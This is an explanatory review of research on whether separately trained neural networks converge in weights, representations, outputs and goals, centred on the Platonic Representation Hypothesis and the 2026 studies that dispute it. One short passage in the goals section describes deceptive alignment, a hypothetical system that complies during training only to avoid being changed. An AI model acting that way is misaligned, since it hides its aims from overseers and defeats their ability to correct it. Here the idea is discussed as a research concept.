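# Do Independently Trained Neural Networks Converge or Diverge?

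## What it means for separately trained networks to be alike

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or text, passes it through successive layers of simple units, and produces an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. Developers start with random weights and use an optimisation procedure to adjust them until the outputs fit the training data. Two teams can do this separately and end up with networks that score equally well.

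Researchers disagree about whether separately trained networks are alike in any deeper sense. Some report that different kinds of networks come to represent the world in the same way. Others report that networks trained with the same recipe, and with equal scores, behave differently once the inputs change. They disagree partly because they are comparing different things.

### Runs, seeds and setups

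Training uses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. At each step, gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, finds the change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws these batches at random. A training run is one complete training, from starting weights to finished model.

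The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small language models with many runs of each size, the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed does not change the training setup, which is everything else the developer chooses: the data, the architecture (how many layers and units, and how they connect), the objective, the optimiser and the order of training stages.

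When comparing runs with different seeds, one has to check what the seed changed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results for three seeds per setting, but because of a quirk in the code, the seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the training data. The spread across the three runs therefore probably understates what a full change of seed would produce.

### Five levels of comparison

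Researchers can compare two trained networks by their weights, their representations, their outputs on familiar inputs, their outputs on unfamiliar inputs, or their goals. Networks that are alike in one of these respects often differ in another.

Comparing weights is a poor way to tell whether two networks are alike in other respects, because networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units (units between the input and the output) within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 possible orderings for a modest network with three layers of 512 units. Only the random seed determines which one a training run arrives at. The paper also presents algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's. Blending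 the weights of two independently trained image networks raised the loss before this reordering but not after it, so much of the distance between their weights came from the order of their units. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, reordering reduced the rise in loss but did not eliminate it.

Networks' weights also diverge easily. For *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a network partway, copied it, slightly changed one copy, and then trained both on identical batches with all other randomness removed. Early in training, a small change to a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions with similar performance, but the same change later in training did not.

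A representation is the vector of internal activations by which a network encodes an input. Two networks have similar representations to the extent that they place the same inputs in the same relations to one another. For instance, both might put wolves nearer to dogs than to lorries. The definition concerns relations because the raw coordinates mean little. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a cloud of points and a rotated copy of it can differ in every coordinate while all the distances inside them agree. Researchers measuring similarity must therefore decide which transformations to ignore, and they can ignore too many. For example, a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation can count almost any two representations as equivalent once a layer has more units than there are test inputs.

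Two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Each network's output forms a picture that shows its behaviour on every input it can receive, and each hidden unit can also be shown as a picture. One network draws a skull and came from a website where people bred images by selecting the ones they liked. Another network can be trained with SGD to draw the same skull, but its hidden units look nothing like those of the first. Because the two networks came from very different search processes, the example leaves open how often changing only the random seed would produce such a difference.

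Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can give nearly the same probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. The proof covers a broad family of models, including standard classifiers and language models that predict the next word. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then, under a mild condition, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. To show that near-equality isn't enough, the proof takes a model that groups its inputs into clusters, one per label, and makes a second model by rearranging the clusters together with the vectors that represent the labels. As those vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, so the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero, but their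 clusters are still arranged differently. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations among networks that performed about equally well after training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

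Networks can perform alike on in-distribution inputs, which are of the same kind as the training data, but differently on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from that data in some systematic way. Yang and Park (2026) give a clear example in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small language models, differing only in seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' losses after this stage were within 5 per cent of one another. Yang and Park then trained each model further on a new task, finding the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each training question were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The median model answered 89 per cent of such same-group questions correctly, but on test questions that mixed the two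 groups, accuracy ranged from 7 per cent to 50 per cent across the models.

To find the cause, Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's outputs, but accuracy on mixed questions stayed very low. When they trained the same two models to imitate the good model's internal representation instead, accuracy rose to 28 and 27 per cent. In this setting, then, a difference in representations that hardly showed on familiar inputs governed behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The city task is a toy problem, but a similar transfer worked in language models with 160 and 410 million weights.

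Goals form a separate level because a network can fail on an unfamiliar input without pursuing a different goal. A system has a goal when it acts competently towards some outcome across a range of situations, and many networks, such as image classifiers, have no goal in any useful sense. Two systems with different goals behave identically wherever both goals call for the same action. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk by the alignment researcher Hubinger, describes an extreme case in which a system does what its trainers want only to avoid being changed by training. Throughout training, it would look just like a system that shares its trainers' aims.

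### A model with two weights

A simple linear model shows how the same training procedure can produce models with equal scores but different behaviour. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the inputs. In every training example, both inputs and the target equal the same value x, so the squared error is (w1 + w2 − 1)²·x². Any weights that sum to 1 therefore have zero training error, including (0.5, 0.5) and (40, −39), but these two pairs give different outputs whenever x1 and x2 differ.

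Suppose gradient descent starts from the weights (a, b). The error depends on the weights only through their sum, so its slope is the same with respect to w1 as with respect to w2, and every step adds the same amount to both. With a suitable step size the sum moves to 1. The difference w1 − w2 stays at its initial value, a − b, for the whole of training. Solving w1 + w2 = 1 and w1 − w2 = a − b together gives the end point:

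w1 = (1 + a − b)/2 and w2 = (1 − a + b)/2.

For an input unlike any in training, (1, −1), the trained model outputs w1 − w2. This equals a − b, so the starting weights alone determine the output.

| Starting weights | Finished weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | −0.6 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

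More data of the same kind would not help, because they contain no information about the difference between the weights. This result is an instance of a more general one. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that when a linear model has more weights than training examples and can fit them all, any perfect fit that gradient descent reaches is the one closest to its starting weights, whatever the step size.

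D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training setup underspecified when it can return many models that score equally in-distribution but differ elsewhere. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The example here is such a system, with one equation, w1 + w2 = 1, and two unknowns. The input (1, −1) is a small stress test, an evaluation built to reveal differences that ordinary held-out test data does not show. The paper distinguishes underspecification from a plain mismatch between the training data and the eventual use, which would give every identically trained model the same defect rather than make the models disagree with one another.

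Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples, as quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025). In the two-weight model, the bias favours the perfect solution nearest the starting weights.

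Adding a slight penalty on the size of the weights to the loss changes the bias. Gradient descent then ends close to the smallest perfect solution wherever it starts, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves for linear models in general. Here that solution is (0.5, 0.5). The penalty steadily shrinks the difference between the weights, so with enough training every run outputs 0 on (1, −1), even though the data still do not determine that output. Runs can therefore agree because of the data or because of a bias they share, and their agreement alone does not show which.

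Hubinger illustrates a shared bias with coloured shapes. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and is then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by form fit the training data equally well, so the network's bias determines which rule it learns. Hubinger reports that networks consistently sort by colour.

Full-sized networks have more complicated biases, but they show an effect similar to the penalty's. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the random starting weights in a nine-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. Under plain SGD with small steps, the networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images at every starting size. But average accuracy on held-out images fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest size to 58.6 per cent at the largest,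 and training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight, and disappeared with a well-tuned SGD recipe that used larger steps and a weight penalty. The parallel with the two-weight model is loose, because the size of the starting weights is part of the setup rather than the seed, and because these networks already differ in-distribution. The experiment does show that the inductive bias cannot be determined from the architecture or the name of the optimiser.

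### Path dependence and the reachable region

Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), define path dependence as the sensitivity of a finished model's behaviour to the details of training. What a network happens to learn early shapes the finished model when path dependence is high, but later training overwrites these early accidents when it is low, so similar runs produce models that behave in much the same way. Because the definition concerns behaviour, the scattered weights that Kwok and colleagues observed do not by themselves establish high path dependence.

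Hebbar and Hubinger list several strands of the idea. They suspect that these go together but don't claim to have shown it. Two of them need to be distinguished here. Variance across seeds is how much finished models differ when the setup stays fixed. Sensitivity to small changes in setup is how much they differ when, for example, two laboratories follow broadly the same approach but implement the details differently.

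The two-weight model shows that training can give the same result across seeds and still depend on other choices. A developer who always starts from (0, 0) will see no variance across seeds, but a different fixed start would change the answer on (1, −1), as would rescaling one of the inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues give a similar case with natural gradient descent, a variant of gradient descent that measures distance between weights differently. Starting from the same weights, with no randomness, different step sizes led to different solutions that fit the training data perfectly. Rerunning one setup with many seeds would not have revealed this.

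The reachable region is the set of models that some realistic choice of seed and training setup would produce. It is smaller than the set of models that would score well. In the two-weight case, the perfect models form an infinite line, and together they give every possible answer on the input (1, −1). If developers draw each starting weight from between −0.5 and 0.5, plain gradient descent reaches only the stretch of that line between (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the answers run from −1 to 1. The weights (40, −39) are also perfect, but no such run will reach them. With the penalty, the stretch shrinks almost to a point. The size of the region depends on the range of seeds and setups that developers would actually use.

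The width of the reachable region matters to arguments about what kinds of AI people will build. A system that does well in training and then acts on goals nobody intended may be possible even if no likely training run would produce it. If the region is narrow, one finished model is good evidence about the next, perhaps even about a competitor's, but if it is wide, each model needs its own examination, and a developer's incidental choices could decide what sort of system results. A narrow region can still be unsafe. If the right answer on (1, −1) were 0.4, every run with the penalty would get it wrong, and comparing the runs would not expose the error.

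## The claim that vision and language models share a representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest argument that training reaches only a narrow range of models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that the representations of networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside, with pictures and sentences corresponding to the shadows. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" both come from apples, so a vision model and a language model should represent the relationship between apples and oranges in much the same way once each has learned its own data well enough.

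The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that strong models represent things alike, an idea earlier researchers had named the Anna Karenina scenario after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The second is that their shared representation reflects the world rather than something else the models have in common. Comparing vision models with language models is meant to test this second part. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, strong models trained on the same dataset might become alike by learning its quirks. A model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text have no dataset in common.

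The claim is only about representations, not about outputs or goals.

### The kernel and the mutual nearest-neighbour score

A vision model's coordinates have no direct counterpart in a language model, so Huh and colleagues compare the similarities inside each model. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns the similarity of their representations. If f(x) is the vector for input x, the kernel is the dot product

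K(x, y) = f(x)·f(y),

which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Suppose one model represents an apple, an orange and a lemon as (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). All the vectors differ, but in both models the kernel is 0.8 for apple and orange, 0.6 for orange and lemon, and 0 for apple and lemon. The second set is the first turned through a right angle.

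The same comparison can be made between a vision model and a language model using captioned pictures. The vision model's kernel gives the similarity of pictures i and j, and the language model's kernel gives the similarity of captions i and j.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how far two kernels agree about which items are close together. For each item, one lists the k nearest pictures according to the vision model and the k nearest captions according to the language model, and divides the number of items on both lists by k. The score is the average of these shares. Here is an invented case with five captioned pictures and k = 2:

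| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | ball, pear | pear, ball | 1 |
| Pear | apple, ball | apple, ball | 1 |
| Red ball | apple, pear | racket, apple | 0.5 |
| Tennis racket | ball, apple | ball, bus | 0.5 |
| Bus | racket, ball | racket, ball | 1 |

The score is 0.8. The order of the neighbours does not matter, so the apple counts as full agreement. A score must also be compared with the score expected by chance. With only four other items to choose from, two random lists of two would share half their entries on average, so the chance score here is 0.5. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, it is about 0.01.

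Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and found only a very weak trend. The trend became clearer as they limited the comparison to fewer nearest neighbours. They defend this local measure by arguing that the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their evidence therefore mainly concerns which things a model places close together, and much less the overall layout of its representation.

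### What the two experiments found

The first experiment compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, ranging in size from tiny to giant. The other 61 were ResNets, an older kind of image network. Sixty of these were trained and one was untrained. The ResNets' training images, real and synthetic, came from many collections. Huh and colleagues measured each model's competence by counting how many of 19 classification tasks it solved. A model solved a task if a simple classifier built on its representation reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by competence and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

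However, the models differed in training data as well as competence. Some were trained on synthetic images and others on photographs, and either difference could make weak models unlike one another. The experiment also compared training setups rather than random seeds, so it does not show how much repeated runs of one setup would differ.

For the second experiment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision transformers and the captions to language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. They measured each language model's skill by how well it predicted 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this skill, and better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained together with a text model on captioned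 pictures, was the most similar to the language models, but it became less similar after further training on image labels alone. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions or labels, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. That is about sixteen times chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or "major differences left to explain". *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds scores of about 0.5 between two vision models or two language models. The 0.16 is also a best case, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation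 Hypothesis* (2026) and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) have since re-examined the trend more strictly, with mixed results.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might converge. One is that general models have to perform many tasks. A representation that works for ten tasks must also work for any five of them, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of suitable representations. Predicting the next word of varied text amounts to many tasks, and larger datasets add more constraints.

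Narrowing the set of possible solutions does not necessarily make them more similar. Suppose any number from −1 to 1 solves a task. Two solutions picked at random then differ by 2/3 on average. If adding a second task leaves only −1 and 1 as solutions, the average difference rises to 1.

The argument also assumes that tasks determine the representation, but tasks constrain it only through the outputs. The two skull-drawing networks are a counterexample. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often splits a single concept into disconnected, redundant pieces, and they doubt that scale alone will fix this. Nielsen and colleagues, who also prove that similar outputs don't guarantee similar representations, suggest that the inductive biases of larger models may make their representations more similar.

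Another proposed cause is network size. If one representation is best, small networks may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations, while large networks can all learn it. This assumes that there is a single best representation, that different objectives favour nearly the same one, and that training finds it. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a larger network can express more good solutions as well as better ones. In the two-weight model, an infinite line of solutions tied for best.

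The remaining cause is meant to explain which of these solutions networks learn. Huh and colleagues propose that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias strengthens with size. Wilson (2025) gathers evidence for this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. After training, larger networks can be compressed into less memory than smaller ones, and larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions. Wilson calls it an open question why the bias strengthens with size. One possibility is that as weights are added, the number of weight settings that give simple solutions grows faster than the number that give complicated ones.

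For this bias to make all networks alike, the same solutions must also count as simple for all of them. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the usual preference to the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its summed input. Networks had different biases when they used new activation functions learned for particular tasks. The new functions did better than the standard ones on tables of data and on predicting numerical values, but the best ones for classifying images were almost the same as the standard ones. Which solutions count as simple for a network therefore depends partly on its design. All the models in the picture-and-caption experiment were transformers, so a bias from that architecture could account for some of their similarity.

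### Why an ideal learner's kernel equals pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical account of what the shared representation might be. They imagine a world of discrete events. Each event always produces the same observation, such as an image or a phrase, and no two events produce the same one.

A contrastive learner has to distinguish positive pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, whose members were drawn independently. It scores a pair (a, b) by the dot product f(a)·f(b).

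Let p be the share of training pairs that are positive, P(a, b) the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and P(a) the overall probability of observing a. The learner meets a and b as a positive pair with probability p·P(a, b), and as a negative pair with probability (1 − p)·P(a)·P(b). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the pair is positive:

p·P(a, b) / [(1 − p)·P(a)·P(b)].

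Taking the logarithm separates the part that depends on a and b from the part that does not:

log odds = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + log[p / (1 − p)].

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce, zero if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often. The second term is a constant, c. The standard loss for telling positive pairs from negative ones is lowest when the score equals the log odds, so the ideal learner has

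f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.

For example, suppose four colours are equally common. If colours were paired independently, the ordered pair (red, orange) would make up 1/16 of positive pairs. If it makes up 1/8 instead, its PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. If (red, blue) makes up only 1/32, its PMI is about −0.69. The ideal learner therefore places red nearer to orange than to blue, even though it has no information about how the colours look.

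Some tables of similarities cannot come from the dot products of any set of vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that the required table can, with a suitable constant, if the world is smooth enough. They acknowledge that this condition is strict. It requires that different events never occur together more often than chance, that their PMIs are nearly equal, and that each event recurs near itself often enough. Red and orange in the example violate it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed, since models could converge without matching the PMI exactly.

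The last step extends the result from one kind of data to two. If each event has exactly one image and one phrase, two images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding phrases do. Both datasets therefore have the same table of PMIs, so the two learners' kernels agree up to a constant even though neither learner was trained on the other's data.

Huh and colleagues tested this on colour. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, calculated the PMIs, and arranged the colours so that the distances between them reflected those PMIs. They also arranged 20 colour words using the representations from each of two language models. All three arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect human perception. Colour is a favourable case, because pictures show it directly and languages have common words for it.

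### When pictures and words carry different information

The derivation requires each event to have its own image and its own phrase. Huh and colleagues point out that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. Suppose red apples and green apples each have probability 0.1 and limes have probability 0.2. Green apples and limes form a positive pair with probability 0.04, twice the chance rate, so their PMI is 0.69. For red apples and limes, the probability is 0.01, half the chance rate, so their PMI is −0.69. If the text uses "apple" for both kinds, the combined probability is 0.05 against a chance rate of 0.04, which gives a single PMI of 0.22. The image learner therefore has two different similarities to limes where the text learner has one, and further training on this text would not separate red apples from green ones.

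The argument also fails if one event can have many descriptions, because the text learner may then represent the choice of words, which the picture contains no information about. Some things are also very hard to convey in the other medium. Huh and colleagues mention the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which is hard to put into words, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a picture.

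"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes a weaker hypothesis for kinds of data that share only part of their information. It says that the amount of shared information and the capacity of the models limit how similar their representations can become. To test this, the researchers used a language model to shorten detailed picture captions to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher similarity between vision and language models.

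In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) varied the shared information more directly. They built artificial datasets with two kinds of input and a label that depended partly on features present in both and partly on features present in only one. They trained a separate network on each kind of input and compared the representations. The maximum similarity fell as the label depended more on unshared features. Adding layers raised similarity considerably when most of the relevant information was shared, but much less when it was not. They found a similar limit with large vision and language models after deleting characters from the Wikipedia captions and adding noise to the pictures. This limits the argument from size, because a bigger network cannot recover information missing from its input.

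The scores may also depend on the choice of test data. Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher who advised three of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. Much of what people see is harder to put into words, and scores would probably be lower on such material.

### A theorem for models trained to predict representations

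*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for another type of learner, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns by predicting the representation of one input from that of a related input. In the form the theorem covers, one term in the loss simply pulls the two representations together. A second term keeps the representations spread out, since otherwise the network could give every input the same vector.

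The theorem says that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. Rotations leave dot products unchanged, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score would be 1. There are several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and each kind of data shows every state in a distinct way.
- Each network reaches the lowest possible loss on the full distribution of data, not just on a sample.
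- The related pairs link the same states of the world, with the same frequencies, in every kind of data.
- The best solution is unique up to rotation.

The proof rewrites each network's loss as a function of states instead of pixels or words, which is possible because each observation identifies one state. Since the related pairs are the same for each network, the rewritten losses are identical and have the same best solutions. By the last condition, these solutions differ only by a rotation.

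Balestriero and LeCun also show when that last condition holds for one common type of JEPA. The states can be treated as points joined by links, which are stronger between states that more often form related pairs. The best representation with k coordinates uses the k patterns that change least along the links. These patterns are unique up to rotation if the next pattern changes clearly more than the kth.

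The argument depends mostly on the condition about related pairs, because it requires the developers of both models to make the same choices about which situations belong together. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the two models' pairs differ, the mismatch between their representations stays below a bound that grows with the difference between the pairs and shrinks as the gap widens. In 300 simulated worlds, the mismatch never exceeded 18 per cent of the bound.

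The choice of training pairs also affects how well a language model matches a vision model. Two people's captions of one photograph share the scene, but two fragments of one caption also share its wording. A network trained on fragments can therefore reduce its loss by representing the wording, which doesn't help it match a vision model. Balestriero and LeCun argue that ordinary language models have a similar problem, because the beginning of a document and its next word share an author and a style. They show that the next-word loss has the same two-part form as a JEPA's, but they present the rest of this argument as a prediction to test. Two language models with identical outputs can also have representations that differ by an invertible linear map. Unlike a rotation, such a map can stretch the space and change which inputs are neighbours, so even two perfect language models need not have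 the same kernel.

To test the prediction, they trained text networks of the same size on the same captions of 29,000 photographs and compared each with a separately trained image network. The average mutual nearest-neighbour score over three seeds was 0.062 for the network trained on pairs of captions, 0.047 for the one trained on fragments of one caption, and 0.042 for the one trained to predict the next word. The order was the same for every seed. An untrained text network scored 0.010, the level of chance, so a shared architecture alone does not produce the similarity.

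They then trained a text network with 109 million weights on texts about 940 million web images. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used, it scored 0.184 against DINOv2. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 660 times as many weights, scored 0.154, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.151. Another network with 109 million weights, trained to predict the next word of the same web texts, scored 0.111.

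An important reservation about the comparison with the large language models is that two of the three texts for each web image came from an AI captioner that processes pictures through CLIP. Those texts already carried information learned from matching pictures to words. In a smaller test, replacing them with a paraphrase of the image's original web text cut the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The 0.184 score was also sensitive to the setup. It is an average over three seeds, and a fourth run with twice the effective weight on the term that spreads out representations reached only 0.121. The comparison with next-word prediction is firmer because both networks learned from the same texts.

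None of these experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. DINOv2, for example, learned from pairs of crops of the same photograph, which also share viewpoint and lighting. Still, the results count against a strong reading of the original hypothesis. Huh and colleagues argue that scale brings representations together regardless of other modelling choices, though more efficiently with some methods than with others. At the scales tested here, changing the training objective made more difference than increasing the number of weights hundreds of times over.

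### Limits that the hypothesis's authors state

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how to measure representational similarity. They also say that convergence has so far appeared mainly in vision and language. Robotics, for example, has no standard way of representing the world yet, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of data. They concede that models may be growing alike partly because researchers share habits and hardware, which has little to do with the world being represented.

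Their argument covers only systems that must do well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may gain little from using the same representation, and the most efficient solution for either could be a shortcut that ignores most of reality. Many experiments that find divergence use small networks trained on a single narrow task, such as Yang and Park's city models. Differences among those networks are compatible with the hypothesis, and convergence among large general models would be little evidence that narrow ones converge.

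## Stricter measurements of the shared representation

The evidence that vision and language models share a representation came from comparing the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,024 captioned pictures, using whichever two layers matched best. In 2026, researchers disputed each of these choices and then disputed one another's corrections.

### Similarity that arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, shows that large networks can score as similar even when they have nothing in common. One reason is their width, the number of coordinates in a representation. Take two networks whose coordinates all vary independently and by the same amount. With endless inputs, no coordinate of one network would correlate with any coordinate of the other. With n inputs, small accidental correlations remain, and the square of each averages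 1/(n − 1). If the networks have d₁ and d₂ coordinates, there are d₁·d₂ such correlations, so their squares add up on average to

d₁·d₂ / (n − 1).

CKA, the all-pairs measure, divides this sum by a quantity that grows roughly as √(d₁·d₂). For two networks of width d, the chance score is therefore of order d/n. For pure noise it is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated networks with 4,096 coordinates each would score about 0.8 on 1,024 inputs. Real representations vary along fewer directions and have lower chance scores, but those scores still tend to rise with width.

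Width affects the mutual nearest-neighbour score much less. If the two networks are unrelated, each entry on one list of k neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the other list, whatever the width. For the original experiment that chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so width cannot account for the score of 0.16.

Depth is the other source of spurious similarity, because researchers commonly report only the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. Two networks with L₁ and L₂ layers have M = L₁·L₂ pairs of layers, any of which could score highly by chance. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum can be as high as μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum CKA scores for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

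They correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, compute the score again, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled datasets exceed. An observed score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1. For a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and search for the maximum again each time, so the threshold also reflects the benefit of searching.

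Gröger and colleagues applied this test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely a rotation can bring two sets of points together, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives most weight to close pairs of items showed no similarity after calibration, so the models placed the same items near each other but not at similar distances.

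On this basis they propose that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the original hypothesis, since two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods. The change is smaller than the new name suggests, because Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA and had relied on the neighbour score.

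### A comparison set of millions

*Back into Plato's Cave*, by Sophia Koepke, Alexei Efros and two colleagues, questions the neighbour score too. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, first a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from the web. With k = 10, the score between DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion weights fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

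A sparse set makes agreement easy because it offers few alternatives. If a query shows a car and the set contains only one other car, that car will be the nearest neighbour in both models, even if they organise cars quite differently. Once there are thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption about the same make. Both are reasonable, but they no longer match. The neighbours did become closer as the set grew to a million. The average similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2, and the average for captions rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model.

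The overlap expected by chance also falls as the set grows. With 15 million items it is below one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a tiny overlap, even one far above chance, indicates only partial agreement.

The score stayed stable when they kept k at n/100 as the set grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1 per cent, but the closest 1 per cent of a million items is 10,000 items, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is coarse.

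An earlier experiment in *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) fits this reading. It compared pictures with correct captions, unrelated captions, and captions that were wrong in one detail, such as the colour of a ball. Four similarity measures easily separated correct captions from unrelated ones, but scored captions with one wrong detail almost the same as correct ones. This is partly because the measures compare the layout of a whole collection, which changes little when each caption changes by a word or two.

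Scores between models that process the same kind of data fell much less in the enlarged sets. They stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for two language models and for DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, so enlarging the set does not make scores collapse for every pair of networks. A vision model and a language model could disagree simply because they receive different information. Two language models both learn from text, so their similarity is better evidence about what separate training runs have in common. However, the two language models in this test came from one family and differed mainly in size.

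*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) included a closer test of repeated training, comparing language models that differed in seed as well as models of different kinds. As the sets grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The fitted slopes imply that, over the same range, pairs of vision models lost a little over half of their score, while language models with different seeds lost only about 4 per cent. The seed comparison included only four pairs, all of models with 410 million weights.

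Shi and colleagues also argue that the score falls at least partly because the scale of the comparison changes. When the set grows and k stays at ten, the tenth neighbour moves closer to the query, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the models share less than before. Koepke and colleagues would agree about the scale, but they think a claim of full convergence has to hold at short distances too.

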